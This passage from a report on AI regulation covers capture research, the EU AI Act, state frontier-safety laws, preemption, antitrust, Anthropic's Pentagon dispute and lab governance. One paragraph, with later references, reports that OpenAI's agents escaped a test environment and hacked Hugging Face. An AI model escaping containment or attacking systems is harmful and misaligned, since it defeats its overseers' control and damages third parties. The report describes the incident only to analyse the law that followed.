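Two researchers read each article separately and labelled the mechanisms they saw in it. They chose exactly the same ones for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and kept only the labels that both accepted. For example, one article described a partnership between Mistral and Helsing, a German defence start-up. One researcher labelled it as economic coercion of the German government and the other didn't. The team dropped the label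 after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat.

The final count was 249 instances, and all but 11 of the articles contained at least one. Attempts to influence public debate were the most common, followed by evasion of privacy, copyright, competition and labour laws. About half the articles also contained an argument for the industry's position. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

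Because initial agreement was low, another team might well have reached a different total. The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the private forum but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. People who already worry about capture probably share more stories about lobbying, while a news agency reports what happened at a summit. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, since most of it never reaches the news.

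The list also includes conduct that wouldn't ordinarily be called capture. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't necessarily influenced a regulator, and hype about a product may be aimed at customers. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is most useful to journalists and officials who want to know what to look for, and its 249 instances are much weaker evidence of how far companies control AI policy.

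### Who gives regulators their evidence?

American rulemaking leaves a written record that researchers can examine. Before issuing a rule, a federal agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone and must consider them. Some scholars fear that companies use this process for information capture, supplying so much technical material that regulators come to depend on them.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing those under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text. A language model then picked out the sources that each comment cited. In comments the researchers had also marked by hand, it found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations,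 depending on their format.

Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. The researchers note that this fits badly with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

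Trade associations should often be counted as part of the industry, and including them changes the picture somewhat. They cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Companies may be leaving the formal argument to their trade associations.

Tran and colleagues also found that more than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. Those 38 were thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

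This is good evidence that companies are not overwhelming regulators with citations, but much weaker evidence about whether they have an information advantage. A company's most valuable knowledge, such as how it trained a model or what went wrong in testing, is often unpublished, so there would be nothing to cite. Companies can also pass information to officials in meetings that leave no public record.

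Citations also don't show whose comments changed a rule. Earlier studies of American rulemaking by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which Tran and colleagues review, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments were not accompanied by a change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments they rejected, particularly those from wealthy groups, perhaps to protect the rule from a later lawsuit. Many of the AI proposals have not become rules, so nobody can yet run the same test on them.

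### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that large developers support safety rules to keep competitors out. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $40 million spends half of its revenue. Ball adds that a rule for frontier models can come to cover smaller firms. If it applies to every model above a fixed level of computing power, ordinary models will eventually cross that level as technology improves.

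The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, describes AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. The name comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they could sell more illegal alcohol. By analogy, AI safety advocates could be sincere and still help large companies get a law that suits them.

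In most of the positions that Yew and Judge collected from 2021 to 2024, large developers asked for looser safety rules or more exceptions. If they had wanted the rules as a barrier to competitors, they would have asked for strict ones with few exceptions. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act. The AI Alliance, a group whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. OpenAI argued in 2023 that governments should help improve the young science of risk evaluation. Anthropic said in 2024 that because this science was young, legislation should not be too prescriptive or come too early.

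In August 2024, Anthropic told California's governor that the benefits of the amended SB 1047, an AI safety bill, probably outweighed its costs. This fits the theory that incumbents want regulation to keep out competitors, but it is also what one would expect from a company that believed its own warnings about AI.

Ball, a critic of centralised regulation, agrees that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to shut out competitors. The most common arguments in Birhane and colleagues' articles, about innovation and red tape, also favour less regulation. The evidence that large companies have been seeking strict safety laws is therefore fairly weak. A strict law might still help them unintentionally, since compliance costs fall hardest on small firms.

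Yew and Judge accuse companies of using safety work to avoid binding rules. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that programmers could design software to reduce the burden of obeying the law. File-sharing networks, for example, made copyright harder to enforce. Yew and Judge think some AI techniques work similarly. A company can train a model on synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, and then argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the data describe no real person.

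On one account, AI companies influence future laws through safety evaluations. They promise to add safeguards if tests show a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise. Yet they also say the science of testing is too young to write into law. Governments then put money and staff into improving the tests while the companies' voluntary promises remain in place.

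The two claims about testing can both be true, because a test may be good enough for a company's own policy, which it can revise within weeks, but a poor basis for a law that takes years to change. Immature tests are still a weak reason to oppose every kind of law, because a government can require a company to publish its results or admit outside testers without first deciding which score is dangerous.

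Yew and Judge's evidence shows what companies argued more clearly than what effect those arguments had, and they don't claim that safety techniques don't work. The strongest evidence of influence is that the final AI Act exempts many open-source systems, as Google had requested. Carpenter's caution applies here too, because many universities and volunteer programmers also benefit from open-source software. Yew and Judge also found that European Parliament documents describe Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model checks outputs against written principles, as a way to ensure that the model follows them. This description overstates what the technique can do, because no training method can guarantee that.

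### Could other industries capture an AI regulator?

Most writers on regulatory capture worry about AI companies, but Ball is at least as concerned about the professions AI threatens, such as teaching, medicine, law, banking and journalism. These professions are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. If a single agency had authority over all advanced AI, each would know where to apply pressure, and they might get the agency to slow development or make products less useful. Ball cites a Nevada Senate bill as an example of requiring licensed professionals to review AI output that competes with their profession's work.

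In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball imagines a regulator that lawmakers create only to prevent catastrophes. Under pressure from interest groups and the politicians who listen to them, its staff would gradually begin to regulate how people use AI in ordinary work. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle conflicts between professions and consumers openly rather than hand them to a supposedly technical agency.

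Ball's argument is a good reason to give a regulator a narrow, clearly written mandate, but a weaker reason to have no regulator at all. Legislatures are also open to lobbying, and his Nevada example is a legislative bill. Ball accepts that interest groups will put pressure on any form of AI regulation. AI companies and the professions may also partly offset each other's influence, since an agency that hears from both has less reason to depend on either.

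Ball also cites *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who argue that capture is a matter of degree. They distinguish weak capture, in which an industry makes regulation less useful but the public is still better off than with none, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it. In Olson's example, capture would be weak if the five firms diluted the rule so that each person gained $25 instead of $40. It would be strong if they turned the rule into a barrier against new competitors and higher prices cost each person $60, since that would exceed the $40 gain by $20. Abolishing the agency makes sense only under strong capture, because under weak capture each person would lose the remaining $25.

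### Making capture harder

If capture is a matter of degree, governments can reduce it by closing particular channels of influence. Publishing records of meetings makes private lobbying easier to trace. Limits on moving between government and industry reduce officials' rewards for favoring companies. Government laboratories and independent research grants give regulators another source of expertise. Wei and colleagues also suggest public advocates, like the groups that represent customers in American electricity cases. These advocates would help with Olson's problem because they would be paid to defend the people with $40 at stake.

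The officials who would have to adopt these safeguards are under the industry's influence. Birhane and colleagues therefore put more hope in public campaigns while capture is under way, although they concede that similar campaigns against tobacco, oil and drug companies have often fallen short.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that private regulators sell oversight services to AI companies, and that the government set the goals and supervise the regulators. Officials might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and could compare what the regulators told them. Ball's own proposal also relies on several competing private bodies.

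Private regulators would have an obvious conflict of interest because they would earn their money from the companies they oversee. Yew and Judge make the same point about AI evaluators and compare them to the credit rating agencies. Banks paid those agencies to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to give good ratings. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might collude with one another or help companies cheat. They write that the government would still need a well-funded supervisor of its own to catch regulators who did this.

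## What can laws and regulators do about it?

Conduct rules govern how a powerful company behaves. They might require it to test its products or report accidents. Structural rules reduce the company's power by changing what it owns or controls, for example by blocking a merger, splitting the company up or making it share data with competitors.

AI safety laws consist almost entirely of conduct rules. Many use company size only to decide who has to comply, exempting smaller companies, so they can be mistaken for measures against concentration. A developer could publish every required report on time and still own the same data centres and have customers who depend on it as much as before. Even so, conduct rules can act as a check on the company.

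### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, unusually direct powers over developers of general-purpose models. All of these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order developers to fix problems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

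The office first used these powers in late August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Some requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that sends misleading information risks a fine, and the office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, thinks they were less simple than that suggests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the office's earlier supervision as very cooperative.

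Publicly known enforcement of these rules in 2026 therefore consists of questions, a modest start. The Act gives the office good access to information. Besides the power to demand documents, the office has a panel of 60 independent experts and separate channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But it has few staff to use these resources. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

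It is too early to know whether the EU's AI Act will withstand pressure. The EU has already postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

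### California and the Hugging Face attack

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from one of these large developers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

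The law makes a developer describe its risk thresholds but lets it choose them. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark call this kind of arrangement a democratic deficit. They think people accountable to the public should decide how much danger to accept in return for faster progress, because that is a question of values. Legislators have often left such choices to industry because they can't translate a general aim, such as preventing disasters, into technical requirements quickly enough.

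In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. California said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's critical incidents include a loss of control that results in death or injury, which probably explains why a break-in that hurt nobody did not qualify. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that the governor should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

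California could also use its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI under those laws, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its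 safeguards.

The court has not ruled on these claims, but the older laws already look more useful than the new one because they let the state demand documents and seek remedies much larger than $1 million. The suit is also some evidence that governments will act against companies they depend on. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But Bonta sued after a spectacular incident that both companies had made public, and a state would find it much harder to act on a danger it had never heard of.

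### New York, Illinois and outside auditors

New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Audits would reduce the heavy reliance of laws like SB 53 on what companies report about themselves, but their value depends on what the auditor can see. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would give auditors full access to a developer's records, staff and systems every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But the auditors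 would only check whether the developer was following its own safety plan, so a developer that promised very little could pass while one with demanding standards failed.

Laws can also reward developers for accepting outside verification. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let developers seek certification from private bodies approved by the attorney general. Certification would have given them a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by their AI. This would encourage companies to accept inspection without forcing them to. It would also weaken lawsuits as a check, because an injured person might lose if a private body had wrongly certified the product.

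### When does a fine deter?

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion is deciding whether to release a model before finishing the safety work that the AI Act requires. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €1.5 billion. If the company sees a 20 per cent chance that the Commission will fine it that much, the expected cost is €300 million. If launching early would earn it €500 million in extra profit, breaking the rule leaves the company €200 million better off on average.

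A penalty outweighs the gain only if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of the penalty, F is its size and G is the gain from breaking the rule. For a gain of €500 million and a fine of €1.5 billion, the chance has to exceed one in three. The table gives the same calculation for other penalties, ignoring exchange rates. Its last row assumes that the developer earns €4 billion a year in profit from European customers and that the Commission shuts it out for three months.

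| Penalty | Cost to the company | Chance needed to outweigh a gain of 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, maximum fine | €1.5 billion | 33 per cent |
| AI Act, half the maximum | €750 million | 67 per cent |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| June federal draft, one violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | No chance is high enough |
| Three months without European customers | €1 billion | 50 per cent |

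Regulators often fine companies far less than the maximum. Google's €890 million fine under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, was only about a quarter of 1 per cent of its parent company's 2025 revenue. Confiscating the profits a company makes by breaking a rule is also a limited deterrent, because the company might get to keep them. If it makes €500 million and has a 20 per cent chance of having to surrender it, its expected loss is €100 million, which leaves an expected gain of €400 million.

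An order to withdraw or fix a model can work better than a fine, because it ends the violation and can cost more the longer the company delays. The calculation also leaves out reasons to obey the law other than fines. Managers may fear losing customers or staff, or believe the safety work is necessary. Those reasons matter most when penalties are as small as SB 53's.

### Washington against the states

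The Trump administration wants a single federal standard to override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. Companies have a reasonable case for it, since they usually sell the same model nationwide. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption.

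The best argument against overriding state AI laws is that Congress has not passed its own, so developers could be left with hardly any specific safety duties. Congress has twice declined to override the state laws, in a 2025 Senate vote and in a later defence bill, so the administration has tried to act without it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, proposed a policy statement under which some state laws would give way to federal rules.

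Alan Butler, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor an agency has the power to cancel state laws. But a legal threat can still lead a state to change its law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had decided lawsuits against it from xAI and the Justice Department. Butler's group says the replacement, which relies mainly on notices to the public, dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may not be the whole explanation, since Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it.

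Congress has moved from debating whether to override state AI laws to debating which ones. A June draft bill would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models and "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Critics quoted in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) saw little difference between federalizing these laws and eliminating them. In July, the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

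Trahan has since proposed that federal law should set a minimum, so that states could keep stricter rules. If Congress required developers to report an incident within 15 days, a state could still require them to report it within three. Which law is stricter is less clear if the state requires faster reports but covers fewer incidents, and companies would probably go to court over such cases. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump. State laws will probably remain the main American AI safety rules for some time.

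### Antitrust

Antitrust law can change a company's power directly. In *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack*, the AI Now Institute blames permissive regulation for letting large technology firms consolidate their power through mergers, acquisitions and circular spending deals. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products.

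Recent American cases suggest that courts are reluctant to break up these companies even when the government wins. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, partly by paying other companies to make it the default. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered it to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive distribution deals, including deals for its Gemini AI app. That ban makes it harder for Google to extend its dominance in search to chatbots. Mehta also treated AI chatbots as a reason for restraint, since they had begun to compete with search.

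The FTC did worse against Meta. It wanted to undo the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. Both lawsuits began in 2020. The leading AI model changes every few months, so a remedy that takes five years may come after the company's advantage has shifted elsewhere.

Regulators have also examined partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff warned that these deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The report did not require anyone to change a contract. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and concluded that none of the three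 qualified for investigation under its merger rules. An investor can have great influence over a developer without the kind of control that merger law was written to cover.

In September 2026, it became public that the FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. Axios reported that the investigation is about AI safety, so it is better evidence that the FTC is interested in the companies' conduct than that the agency is making a new attempt to reduce their power.

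### Can competitors agree to slow down?

After the Hugging Face attack, the state legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint framework for the pace of AI development, with third-party verification. An agreement could solve a collective action problem. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to competitors that don't, even if all of them would prefer more time for safety work.

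The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty restrict agreements between competitors that limit competition, which could include an agreement between AI developers to delay new models. If five developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have to wait for better products, and the companies could keep charging for old ones. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 a society of American engineers told the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and judges could not make an exception whenever an industry thought competition was unsafe.

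Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Developers could agree on how to test for dangerous abilities and still decide separately when to release a model. This would do less to prevent a race, because a company whose model passed quickly could release it at once. Developers can also lobby together for a law that slows everyone down, since American antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government.

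A government could set the pace itself or pass a narrow exemption from competition law. An exemption would need public terms, an expiry date and a ban on discussing prices or customers. Otherwise it could help the biggest companies protect themselves from newcomers in the name of safety. This risk also makes a government rule preferable, because voters and courts can challenge it more easily than a private agreement. The legislators wanted a company agreement mainly because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they said the agreement should not replace legislation.

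### Would fewer developers be easier to supervise?

Some people think concentration helps safety, because fewer developers would have less reason to race each other and officials would have fewer of them to watch. If the AI Office divided its 36 evaluation staff equally among the five frontier developers, each company would get about seven people, compared with less than one if it divided them among the 47 language model developers that the OECD counted.

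This is a good argument for concentrating supervision on a few companies, but regulators can get much of the benefit without encouraging mergers or discouraging new competitors. Touzet recommends that the EU focus on the few providers with the most capable models. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations serves the same purpose by leaving out most developers.

The claim about racing is harder to answer, because two developers might well be more careful than ten. But frontier development is already highly concentrated, and one of the leading companies was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A regulator with only one or two developers to supervise could more easily find out what they were doing, but it would lose the ability to compare their methods. It would also find it harder to impose consequences, because it would hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals, banks and the government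 itself could not replace.

Computer chips illustrate both effects. The US government can restrict China's access to advanced chips largely because so few companies make them. The government is also closely involved with the largest of these companies. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly. It is hard to see an administration as an independent supervisor of a company when the president has helped choose who runs it.

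### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Power taken from companies may end up with the state. Governments already have armies and police forces, and they would be the main source of some of the dangers described earlier, such as automated surveillance. The clearest case so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not want the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use technology it bought for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to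 cut their ties with it. Days earlier, he had proposed using an emergency production law to force Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument for its position. Americans elect the government that commands the military, but not Anthropic's executives. If a few companies supply the most capable AI and can restrict its lawful uses, each could impose its own policy on the armed forces. However, Anthropic was only refusing to sell its product for two purposes, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. The "any lawful purpose" standard also protects citizens only as well as the law does, and legislators wrote most surveillance law before AI could read everyone's messages.

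Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic in August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but found that it had punished the company for criticising the government. An internal Pentagon memo had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising the company's risk level. Anthropic had also received no notice or chance to respond, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains.

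A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a separate case under a different law. It voted two to one to let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company that builds restrictions into its models might prevent them from performing military tasks, though it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

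Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

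The appeals court's reasoning could leave developers caught between safety laws that push them to build restrictions into their models and a defence department that may treat those restrictions as a risk. Dependence on Claude also limited the Pentagon's options. It kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran during the dispute because the model was deeply embedded in military systems, according to Washington Post reporting cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

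An AI regulator with the power to withdraw models could abuse it, for instance by threatening a developer whose chatbot criticised the government. This is a reason to write such powers narrowly. A law could require the regulator to name the specific danger, give the company notice and defend the decision in court. Urgent cases might need an order that takes effect immediately, but it could expire after a few weeks unless a judge extended it.

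## Can companies bind themselves?

A company can restrain itself by giving outsiders some control over its board, or by publicly promising to stop if its technology becomes too dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have done both. Anthropic says it did so because AI could harm people who never dealt with the company, and because laws have not yet caught up. How well such an arrangement works depends on who can enforce it and how easily the company can undo it.

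### Who appoints the directors, and who can sue them?

The directors of an American company choose its chief executive and oversee its management. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them for neglecting their duties. Nobody else has these rights, as Anthropic points out in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, so directors have strong reasons to put profit first.

A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter names a public purpose, which its directors may weigh against profit. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth. The directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing, even if they expected him to run the company badly.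 The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account. But they could have ignored it, and the public could not have sued them, because stockholders keep the same exclusive rights as in any other company.

A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duty to its mission. If it controls a company, its board can appoint and remove that company's directors. The state attorney general acts for the people the nonprofit is supposed to help. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

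Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as someone's grandchildren, who can sue careless trustees. Anthropic uses a purpose trust, which serves an aim and has no beneficiaries, but Delaware law lets the trust's founding agreement name someone else who can sue. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that Anthropic chose itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. The trustees may therefore need to limit the profits of the same people who can sue them for neglecting humanity.

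### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits everyone. It later added a for-profit business, which raised tens of billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors. The nonprofit's board still controlled the business, and in November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to quit, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

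The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. It lost because it could not run OpenAI without the staff, who sided with him. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*, the episode started OpenAI's effort to restructure. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control.

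Jennings issued a statement of no objection in October 2025, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court. In return, OpenAI made commitments to both states. The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors. When those directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board but cannot be a member.

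OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to moving the headquarters out of the state. The state can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. It cannot veto the change, but it can go to court. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, saw "silver linings" in the rule on safety decisions and the committee's power to halt releases, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

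The nonprofit is less independent than these powers suggest. Only two of its directors have to stay off the company's board, so the others can supervise a company they also direct. The nonprofit also owns about a quarter of the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A quarter would have been worth $213 billion at the spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, so halting an important product could have cost the nonprofit billions.

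The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory because it had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to impose them, but its failure supports his conclusion.

The Californian agreement also illustrates structural power. Its opening pages describe the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides and the more than $1 billion a year it contributes to the state's economy, and OpenAI's first commitment is to keep its headquarters in California. Bonta was supervising a company that his state badly wanted to keep. He still obtained real concessions. His later suit over the Hugging Face attack may not show how effective they are, because it relies on other laws.

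### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a nonprofit and then attaching a for-profit business to it, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit business and remove both men. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, as Ruwitch (2026) reports. OpenAI denied ever promising to remain a nonprofit.

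After a three-week trial in spring 2026, nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the case leaves open whether a donor can hold an AI company to such a purpose. But it shows how a three-year deadline for suing can favour a company that changes gradually, because a donor may not know how far the change will go until the deadline has passed.

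### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They hold a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets them elect some of the directors. They can also request information from Anthropic, which may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.

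The original design gave the trust one of five board seats, rising to three. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the board had seven seats, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts four of them as the trust's. The details make that majority less secure:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
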